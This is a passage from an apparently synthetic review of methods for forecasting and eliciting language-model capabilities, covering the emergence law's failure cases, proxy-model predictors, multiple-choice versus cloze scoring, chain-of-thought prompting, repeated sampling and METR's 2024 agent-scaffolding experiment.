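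All these tests share a selection effect. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the 7B and 13B models had emerged but the 3B model had not, so every task was certain to have a threshold not far beyond the 3B model. The set included no tasks without a threshold in that range, so it can't be used to estimate how often the method would falsely predict one.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small two-layer models and predicted when, within a single training run, each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Howe deliberately included runs in which the ability never arises. The early sign was a simpler attention pattern that forms before induction. It gave no false alarms in one artificial language. In a second language, where the simpler pattern was useful in itself, it appeared in all ten runs in which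 Howe had blocked induction. Requiring a behavioural sign at the same time removed these false alarms. The forecasts concern time within a run, not model size, and Howe does not consider them established for frontier models. However, the emergence law has had no comparable test.

### When the predictions break down

Snell and colleagues repeated the fits with parts of the data left out. The table gives the error in nats for some of these fits, and an error above 0.1 counts as a failure.

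| Data in the fit | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Without the two smallest subset sizes | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.634 |
| Without the three smallest subset sizes | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 1.513 |
| Without the two largest dataset sizes | 0.005 | 1.017 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Only one random subset per size (draw 1) | 0.006 | 0.244 | 1.557 | 0.179 |
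| Only one random subset per size (draw 2) | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Without the last checkpoint | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| Without the last three checkpoints | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |

The small subsets mattered most for predictions on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, as one would expect when extrapolating towards little data. Predictions on GSM8K and MMLU were fine without them, but those on MMLU needed the large datasets, which the paper does not explain.

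When the method fails, its error tends to be large. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out a single checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. An error of one nat is four times the difference in loss between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so a forecast that far off is useless. The result also depended on which checkpoints were used. Using every other one of the last six gave an error of 0.037 nats on CommonsenseQA, while using the remaining three gave 1.663.

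The two random draws are the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use the law. They used the same models, benchmarks and dataset sizes, and differed only in which examples were in each subset. Forecasts from one draw succeeded on all four benchmarks, while forecasts from the other failed on three. A forecaster without access to larger models would not know which draw they had. The uncertainty ranges would have given little warning, because in most of the bad failures they also excluded the true value. Fitting each draw separately and distrusting the forecasts if they disagree would help, though Snell and colleagues did not test this safeguard.

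### A forecast for programming problems

Snell and colleagues also applied the law to APPS, a set of programming problems closer to the frontier of the time. Even the largest LLaMA 2 model solved almost none of them when prompted. They fine-tuned the 7B, 13B and 70B models on subsets of the APPS training problems and fitted the law to the results. It predicted a prompted threshold at a loss of 1.361 nats, which they describe as roughly 0.15 nats below the 70B model's loss of 1.5.

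Snell and colleagues then converted this loss into a number of parameters by fitting a smooth curve through the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, which they read off a published graph (1.75 nats at 7B, 1.675 at 13B, 1.575 at 34B and 1.5 at 70B). Meta had trained all the LLaMA 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the loss depends only on model size. On the fitted curve, the threshold corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from about 250 to 500 billion. When they resampled the data instead, the interval widened to between 225 and 830 billion.

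With the number of tokens fixed, compute grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 325 billion parameters would need about 4.6 times the compute of the 70B model. Predicting that far ahead goes slightly beyond what the OpenLLaMA tests supported. The prediction has never been tested, because Meta released no larger model in the series. It is also based on three finished models, while each OpenLLaMA fit used at least six checkpoints.

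The forecast also covers only when a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve APPS problems from a prompt with two solved examples. The same fit implies lower thresholds for models trained on APPS, and fine-tuning existing models was enough to reveal them. E(D) for a large D, where the experiments were run, is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of a model than the extrapolated value for a prompt.

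### How strict is a criterion of 0.1 nats?

An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size because loss falls slowly with scale. As a rough guide, loss falls by 0.1 nats between the 13B and 34B LLaMA 2 models, a 2.6-fold increase in size. At larger scales, the same drop requires a larger increase. The ends of the two APPS intervals put the loss at 1.386 for 244 billion parameters and 1.285 for 830 billion, a drop of about 0.1 nats for a 3.4-fold increase.

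If forecasts may be off by a factor of about 2.5, one that places the threshold at four times today's compute would count as correct for any true threshold from 1.6 to 10 times. That is a loose standard for a fourfold lead. A developer could infer that the ability is likely to appear within the next generation or two of models, but not which one.

The 0.1-nat criterion is a weak test for the shorter leads. Going from the 7B to the 13B LLaMA 2 model takes 1.9 times the compute, the same as the lead on CommonsenseQA, and lowers the loss by 0.075 nats. A forecaster could therefore have ignored the fine-tuning results, guessed that the threshold lay just past the strongest available checkpoint, and probably still met the criterion. Snell and colleagues did not compare the law with this guess. At a fourfold lead the gap is about 0.15 nats and the guess would fail, so the MMLU and GSM8K results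 are better evidence that the law improves on it. The CommonsenseQA prediction was also more accurate than the criterion required, missing by only 0.003 nats.

The exchange rate between loss and parameters comes from a different model series than the four thresholds. OpenLLaMA's developers used another corpus, so 0.1 nats may correspond to a somewhat different factor in parameters for their models. The rate also assumes a fixed number of training tokens, and loss would fall differently if a developer increased tokens along with parameters. The comparison is good enough to show that 0.1 nats is about as large as the shorter leads, but not to convert each error into an exact number of parameters.

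Even a perfect forecast across a fourfold increase in compute would have a short range compared with other scaling predictions. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute. Those smaller models already performed above chance, so there was a trend to extend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts of pass rates were useful when they came from models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute, but unreliable when they came from smaller models.

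### Forecasts that avoid fine-tuning

Fine-tuning dozens of checkpoints is laborious, and several groups have looked for a signal in small models without fine-tuning them. Wu and Lo found one by sorting multiple-choice questions by difficulty (*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2025). Across 56 models, performance on hard questions first got worse with scale and then improved. On easy questions it improved, dipped and improved again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancel, so average performance is flat.

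One hard MMLU question asks in which direction heat does *not* flow. Small models tended to miss the "not" and favoured an answer that would be right without it. Somewhat better models can make this kind of mistake more often than weaker ones, which is why performance may decline before it rises.

Wu and Lo fit separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and measure the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. They extend both curves, average them and convert the result back into accuracy. The method captured the rise on MMLU, an arithmetic task and a set of questions in Persian. But Wu and Lo had located the threshold by eye, using the larger models' results, and cut off the fitting data there, whereas a real forecaster would not know how close the models were to the jump.

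Another approach is to measure how well a small model predicts a good solution that it could not have produced itself. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk et al., 2025) does this with a method called rBridge. A much stronger model, here GPT-4o, writes out its reasoning for every benchmark question. The score is the small model's average prediction error on this text, with more weight on tokens the stronger model was confident about. This weighting reduces the influence of formatting and phrasing that have little to do with the task.

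Koh and colleagues compared models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. On MATH500, the small model's accuracy fell a little during training, while the large model's rose. The small model's rBridge score, however, tracked the large model's accuracy well. A curve fitted between the two explained 87% of the variation on average across six benchmarks, and its error on held-out points was 1.4 percentage points.

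One baseline in the rBridge paper was the small model's accuracy after fine-tuning, an idea credited to Snell and colleagues. Two of the six benchmarks have no training set, so this baseline was averaged over the other four. It explained only 29% of the variation and was off by 5.1 points. On the same four benchmarks, rBridge explained 92% and was off by 1.4 points, so its advantage is not due to the missing benchmarks. Most of the advantage comes from the written reasoning and little from the weighting. Without the weights, rBridge explained 87% of the variation and was off by 1.5 points, averaged over all six benchmarks.

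This result does not refute the emergence law, because Koh and colleagues did not test it. Their baseline does not vary the amount of data or extrapolate to a prompt. It checks only whether one fine-tuned score moves in step with another model's score. More importantly, rBridge has to fit its curve to the large model's own results, and the held-out points lie among others from the same 13B training run. A developer who has a 13B model to supply those results already knows whether it has passed the threshold.

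The method is useful once one large model exists and the developer wants to compare new training data. Koh and colleagues fitted curves on one corpus and used them to predict the scores of a 7B model trained on another. On GSM8K they predicted 8.2% and the model scored 8.3%. On CommonsenseQA they predicted 54.3% and it scored 44.6%, so a curve fitted on one corpus does not always accurately predict the scores of a model trained on another.

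Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also had models process expert solutions, but calculated 80 statistics from each pass. One is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five choices, with more weight on common tokens. They used these statistics to rank 18 reasoning models from different families on six hard benchmarks. A learned combination of the statistics reached an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The combination had an advantage over these two simpler measures because it learned from scores on other benchmarks. The best single statistic, also chosen using scores on other benchmarks, reached 0.54. In addition, Koh and colleagues designed rBridge to compare models within a series, not between families.

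Patel and colleagues followed one 7B model, OLMo 3, through pretraining. They used statistics from checkpoints in the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. On MMLU, the error was 0.1 points. The statistics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, so much of their average advantage comes from avoiding large misses.

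An 18-fold horizon is much longer than the fourfold lead of the emergence law, but the two figures measure different things. Patel and colleagues can convert a statistic into accuracy only if accuracy already varies among the early checkpoints. If every early score is at chance, the statistic can't be matched to accuracy, however smoothly it improves. They used ten benchmarks, mostly of everyday knowledge and simple science, and did not forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tasks, where this problem would be worst. Fine-tuning gets around the problem by raising scores above chance in models that would otherwise score at chance. It seems natural to combine the two methods, using fine-tuned scores for the conversion and the expert solutions for a smooth signal, but none of these studies tests the combination.

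### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

All these methods use a small model in place of a large one, and a good fit among small models does not show that the substitution works. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments on small models can never show this by themselves, so researchers have to check the prediction at a larger scale. The paper accepts that small models sometimes predict large ones very well, particularly on pretraining loss, where one developer forecast the loss of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But such scaling laws often fail when the training data or another part of the recipe changes. Emergent abilities pose a more basic problem, because models below the threshold do not have the behaviour being studied.

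The emergence law is a partial answer to that last objection, because fine-tuned small models do show the behaviour. In König and colleagues' terms, however, it makes a second substitution by replacing the ability to answer from a prompt with the ability to answer after training, and the two may differ. Their example is privacy research. Researchers who save compute by fine-tuning a model repeatedly on private text, rather than including it once in pretraining, overestimate how much the model would remember. Snell and colleagues guard against such a mismatch by extrapolating to very little fine-tuning and checking the result on prompted models. For the four OpenLLaMA benchmarks, this is exactly the check that König and colleagues demand. It is missing for APPS, and in any real forecast it could be run only once the larger model existed.

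Small experiments can also mislead because their results depend on seemingly irrelevant details, such as the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of the same web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. The usual practice of holding all settings fixed can therefore favour whichever dataset suits those settings.

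Very low learning rates largely solved this problem. With them, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model. The finding somewhat weakens the comparison of the two OpenLLaMA versions, since their developers kept most settings the same. The emergence law correctly predicted which version would cross the threshold at a higher loss, but the order might have been different if the settings had been tuned for each corpus.

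### Newer models, reinforcement learning and agents

The published tests of the emergence law use OpenLLaMA and LLaMA 2, both from 2023. Snell and colleagues warned that the law might not hold for other architectures or for models that learn from a stronger model's outputs, because such models may have different abilities at the same loss. Koh and colleagues used a newer series, OLMo 2, for their fine-tuning baseline, but they tested how well scores track each other, not where a threshold lies.

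Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, since developers now use it to build most of a model's reasoning ability. Two studies suggest that forecasts across model size are possible there. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and described the share of failures F on test problems as

log F = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

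where N is model size and X is the amount of reinforcement learning, in compute or data. (Their k and E are not the constants of the emergence law.) The rate of improvement k(N) grows with size but levels off. From models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues predicted the rate for the 72-billion-parameter model accurately. The same form also fitted Llama 3. Performance improved smoothly at every size, though, so these experiments contain no threshold to forecast.

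*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the assumptions of the emergence law. The researchers trained models of 5 million to one billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on worked-out lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final score well. Longer pretraining also made the model improve faster. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

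So pretraining loss may still be a usable horizontal axis after reinforcement learning, at least within one series. On the hardest puzzles, the training brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, and a threshold could shift in cases like this. Neither study tests whether the emergence law extends to reinforcement learning. That would require replacing the number of examples D with an amount of reinforcement learning and checking whether the threshold moves along a similar curve.

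There is even less evidence for agents. Snell and colleagues expected that fine-tuning might work less well on agent tasks, because these combine many skills and training on a narrow dataset may improve only some of them. A forecaster would also need example runs for each task, which cost far more than exam questions. *PACE* (2026) instead selects questions from cheap, ordinary benchmarks whose results can be used to estimate performance on an agent benchmark. Repairing software, for instance, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and simpler tests cover each of these skills. This could make it much cheaper to estimate how well an existing model would do as an agent, but it does not predict the scale at which a model that fails today would begin to succeed.

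## Prompting comparisons: question format, written reasoning and repeated attempts

Adding five solved examples to the prompt did not change the MMLU threshold of the OpenLLaMA models, and a learned prefix did no better. Asking for the text of an answer instead of its letter, having the model write out its reasoning, or letting it try many times can have a much larger effect, also without changing the weights.

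### Choosing a letter and comparing answers

The usual multiple-choice prompt lists the options beside letters and stops just before the answer. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt gives the fact that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters and counts the most probable one as its answer. To answer correctly, the model has to find the right option and connect it to its letter. Researchers call the second skill symbol binding.

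In a cloze test, the tester leaves out the list of options. Each possible answer is placed after the question in turn, and the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score(a) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + …

Here q is the question and a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, points out that the lettered format is unnatural for a model that has only learned to predict the next token. The cloze format is closer to what a base model does in pretraining.

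Cloze scoring can favor short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Suppose a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.3, and each token of a five-token answer a probability of 0.5. The short answer has a total probability of 9% and the long one 3%, so the short one scores higher. If the tester averages over tokens, the long one scores higher. Testers therefore have to fix a scoring rule for each benchmark in advance.

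Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the formats on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the cloze format, which testers normally use for both, the accuracy of the 56 base models improved fairly smoothly with training compute. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU, the weaker models scored near chance and a jump in performance appeared. The jump remained when they graded with the Brier score instead of accuracy.

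Both formats require the same knowledge, so the jump cannot mark the scale at which models acquire it. Many of the weaker models assigned the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones but could not reliably pick its letter. Small models in particular tend to answer "A" whatever the question.

The comparison also helps explain the newer models' lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, models trained after November 2023 had no significant lead over older ones in the cloze format, but in the lettered format they led by about as much as on MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave MMLU as a cloze test, the newer models' lead almost vanished. If the newer models had memorised the test questions, they would probably have kept some advantage in both formats.

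However, a cloze score measures more than knowledge. A model may prefer an answer because it is a common phrase or fits the grammar of the question, and some of the early rise on a cloze test may come from such cues. The model also can't compare the options with one another, so a choice such as "none of the above" makes little sense. The lettered test requires an additional skill, but a model that passes it has at least processed all the options together.

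Symbol binding can be measured separately from accuracy by reordering the answer options. Four options can be listed in 24 orders. A model that binds letters correctly chooses the same answer text in every order, even if that answer is wrong, while a model that always replies "A" chooses each text in only six of the 24. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) used this kind of check on science questions and found large differences between models. OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on a lot of code, was among the strongest. Training on code may help because programs constantly use labels and list positions to refer to other things.

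Solved examples in the prompt made all the tested models more consistent. This seems to conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that going from no examples to five did not shift the threshold on MMLU. Both results could hold if examples strengthen symbol binding in a model that already has some, but cannot create it in a checkpoint that has almost none. A rank-1 change to the weights apparently could create it. Snell and colleagues did not measure consistency, so this is only a plausible explanation.

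Research on models' internal processing also supports the distinction between knowing an answer and labelling it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that models select an option before the prompt asks for a response and link it to its letter later, near the point of output.

Some developers now test models in both formats. For several benchmarks, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a series of open models, gives each model's better score from the two formats, because smaller base models need the cloze format and larger ones can use letters. For MMLU it uses only letters, since all the models it compares do much better with them. This is a sensible way to compare finished models, but cloze scores would be better for forecasting from much smaller ones, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend.

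### Chain-of-thought prompting

Cloze scoring removes a demand that has little to do with the question. Chain-of-thought prompting instead lets the model work through the question in writing before it answers. The examples in the prompt include intermediate steps as well as answers, and the model follows the same format.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight examples by hand and used them in prompts for four sets of arithmetic word problems. They used four different examples for a multiple-choice test. The control prompts had the same questions but gave only the final answers, without the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set that also needs several steps. The GPT-3 models are versions OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

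| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, written steps | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
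| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

The MultiArith columns show that written steps can change the model size at which scores rise sharply. With answers only, PaLM improved by three points between 8 and 62 billion parameters, which would have given a forecaster little reason to expect much from the 62B model. With written steps, the 62B model solved almost three quarters of the problems. LaMDA's answer-only scores stayed below 9% at every size, but its scores with written steps rose sharply at 68 billion parameters.

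The same prompt lowered the scores of the weaker LaMDA and GPT-3 models, so chain-of-thought prompting itself helps only above a certain scale. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei, Tay and colleagues put this threshold at about 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA on maths problems. The threshold varies with the task and the model series. PaLM 8B already gained almost 12 points on MultiArith and rose from 55% to 75% on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, but it gained nothing on GSM8K.

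Wei, Wang and colleagues found that small models failed for several reasons. Their reasoning was often fluent but illogical, and many never reached a final answer that the grading program could read. The lack of readable answers probably explains why the smallest LaMDA model, with about 420 million parameters, fell from 23.5% to 8.3% on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test on which guessing among the five options would give 20%. The researchers also read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions on GSM8K. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question and in 18 it had left out a step. The 540B model corrected many errors of both kinds.

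Three control experiments tested why written steps help. LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it gave only answers and 14.3% when it wrote out steps first. When it wrote only an equation before answering, it solved 5.4%. When it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, it solved 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. When it gave the reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1%, so the model had to be able to use its steps while answering. This last result also counts against the idea that the examples merely help the model access relevant knowledge.

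The number of examples mattered much less than their content. In preliminary tests, going from 8 to 16 answer-only examples produced much less gain than adding written steps. This fits the OpenLLaMA finding on MMLU, though the tasks and models differ. Additional answer-only examples show the answer format again, but the model must still solve the problem in a single step.

The wording of the steps could greatly affect performance. On a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the paper's co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. If the third had not tried, the group would have recorded the task as beyond the model. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on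 what a model can do, and the same evidently applies to any single chain-of-thought prompt.

Even a very small model could benefit from writing out reasoning steps once it had learned to produce them, so the scale at which prompted reasoning starts to help is not a minimum for reasoning in steps. Wei, Tay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out intermediate results for eight-digit addition. This helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Prompted reasoning needed more than a thousand times as much compute to help on word problems, but addition is a much narrower task, so the ratio doesn't measure how much fine-tuning adds.

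### BIG-Bench Hard

The arithmetic results might have applied only to arithmetic, and BIG-Bench Hard offered a broader test. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the benchmark's creators started from BIG-Bench and removed tasks that were too small, lacked human scores or were awkward to grade. They also removed every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks range from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions.

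Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled the collection in 2022, tested models on it with three worked examples per task. With written reasoning, PaLM 540B beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and Codex did so on 17. On several tasks where answer-only scores had stayed flat as models grew, scores with written reasoning began to rise with scale. Models could therefore do some of the tasks thought to be beyond them if they wrote out their reasoning.

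Again the gain depended on scale. *UL2* (2022) compares four instruction-tuned models with and without written reasoning, and gives these percentages:

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, written reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B | 45.3 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 48.6 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 45.9 | 42.7 | 55.7 | 52.2 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 47.5 | 44.9 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
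| Flan-PaLM 540B | 57.9 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 70.9 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, written reasoning lowered the three smaller models' scores by a few points and raised the largest model's by eight. On MMLU, it lowered the scores of all four. Many MMLU questions ask for a fact, and if the model hasn't learned it, writing several sentences first helps little and adds chances for error.

Averages on BIG-Bench Hard also need careful interpretation because a model can do fairly well by guessing. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) count eight tasks with only two possible answers and five more with at most five. They also found shortcuts, such as in a task where the model has to name a shape from drawing commands and the answer is a triangle whenever there are three line commands. A score of 45% is therefore much less impressive than it would be on GSM8K, and a three-point difference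 between prompts may be weak evidence about reasoning.

### Models trained to reason

By early 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of its tasks with a harder one testing similar skills. They increased the difficulty until one general-purpose model and one model trained specifically to reason each scored below 70% on every task, so the results describe problems chosen to be difficult for models of that time. On the new collection, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means over the tasks, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. General-purpose models could also write out their steps, so the gap came mostly from how developers had trained the models, although the models may have differed in other ways.

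Training has also removed most of the old size limit on written reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its much larger model R1. This is a form of distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 83.9% of the MATH500 competition problems and 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems. In 2022, prompting a GPT-3 model of nearly the same size to reason had lowered its GSM8K score from 2.4% to 0.5%.

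The small models of 2022 therefore failed to use written reasoning because they lacked training that later became routine, not because of their size. Some of the distilled model's score comes from earlier training, since DeepSeek built it on a Qwen model already specialised in mathematics. But Wang and Heckel's comparison suggests that training on R1's reasoning also helps.

Current models reason in writing by default, so a tester who wants a baseline without written reasoning has to forbid it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this in December 2025 by requiring immediate answers to fairly easy competition problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also contained meaningless filler, such as a string of counting numbers. The row of dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, but some recent models can evidently use extra tokens for calculation even when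 those tokens carry no information. Performance without written steps also changes with scale and training, so forbidding those steps no longer gives a fixed baseline.

### Repeated attempts

A tester can also leave the prompt unchanged and sample many answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

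For p = 1%, this gives the 63% over 100 attempts mentioned earlier. Ten attempts give only 10%, and reaching 95% takes 299.

Repeated attempts can move an apparent threshold a long way. Suppose four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have success rates per attempt of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. On a test of 100 problems with one attempt each, the first two will probably score zero and the third will solve about one. With 100 attempts per problem, the four models solve about 1%, 10%, 63% and nearly 100%. The same models now seem to cross the threshold with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, because the extra attempts make low success rates detectable.

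The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 1%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it would solve only 43% of them. A forecaster should therefore measure success at several different numbers of attempts rather than extrapolate from the average of single attempts.

Extra attempts add a usable capability only where a check can pick out the correct answer. The check has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare, as they often are for weak models. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% of the attempts are correct, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, and if only 0.01% are correct, that share rises to about 99%.

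When there is no way to check answers, the tester can take the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. In a brief experiment in *UL2*, this raised the score with written reasoning from 53.9 to 57.1, above the 55.4 for direct answers. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 1% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 20% of the time, the vote will pick a wrong answer, and more samples make that more certain. Wei, Tay and colleagues accordingly list self-consistency as having its own threshold, at about 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA.

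The right number of attempts for a test therefore depends on how the model will be used. Someone trying to break into a computer system can run each exploit and see whether it works, so a test with one attempt per problem would understate the danger. A patient given 100 different diagnoses can't check them this way, so the single-attempt score is the better guide for diagnosis.

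## Agent measurements: what tools and scaffolding add

A scaffold lets a model check its work partway through and use the result to choose its next step, whereas in repeated sampling every attempt starts from scratch. Recent comparisons of one model under several scaffolds report differences in measured ability from roughly zero to 44 percentage points. Swapping one competent scaffold for another usually changes little, and many of the large differences arise because one set-up kept the model from acting on what it knew or cut it off too early.

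### One run of an agent

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop of reasoning and acting. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools it can use. The model writes a short thought and names an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit.

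Almost every part of this loop can hide an ability. A model without a suitable program can't open a spreadsheet, however well it understands the contents. If the scaffold can't parse the model's command, a good idea counts as a failure. A scaffold that shortens long outputs may drop a line the model needed, and a small token budget may end the run before the model has written anything. Some scaffolds ask the model for several possible actions and run only the one that a second model rates highest, which helps only if the ratings are good.

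The scaffold's rule for when to stop also matters, especially with weak models. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters under five scaffolds, on 18 tasks that required the model to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 ended without any of the required files. In 85 of those, the model stopped on its own, without an error.

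Adding tools and scaffolding does not always improve an agent's performance. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added components one at a time to a minimal scaffold and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, a set of file tools raised the score by 4.6 points, and helper agents designed for this kind of task raised it by 5.9. Compressing the agent's memory lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the model needed later. All the components together raised the score from 42.9 to 50.3. For agents that use websites, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that a plain agent had a higher average success rate on the WebArena benchmark than agents with added memory or skill modules, with all three models tested.

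### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate how much more an existing model could do with modest extra effort. Evaluators need such an estimate to decide how large a safety margin to leave. METR built its main series of agents on versions of GPT-4 that had the same pretraining, so differences between the agents had to come from OpenAI's later training or from the scaffold.

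The basic scaffold read commands from the model's plain text and offered only a command line and Python. A second version used OpenAI's own format for chat and tool calls. A third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The most elaborate one also generated eight possible actions at every step and ran the one scored highest by a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

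METR tested the agents on 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, estimation problems and difficult science questions answered with web access. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had stopped rising by that point.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023), basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
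| The same model with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. METR's work on the scaffold added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a tester who used either one would have underestimated GPT-4.

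METR gave several reasons its figures might be too high. It had chosen tasks it expected to separate these agents, and it included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. It also spent only a day or two prompting the base model, so more work would probably have raised the 5%.

Other choices could have made the figures too low. OpenAI may have optimised less for dangerous capabilities, leaving more room for improvement, but the tasks did not focus on them. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. It also tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4. With equal attention, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better, which would shrink the difference between the two models and make the scaffold's gain look larger by comparison.

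Question answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the weight, and a better file editor can't help much with those. The 8 points are therefore weak evidence about long programming jobs. The larger step is better supported, and it resembles what Snell and colleagues found on MMLU, where changing the weights brought weak models above chance but changing the prompt did not.

### First scores that better scaffolds overturned

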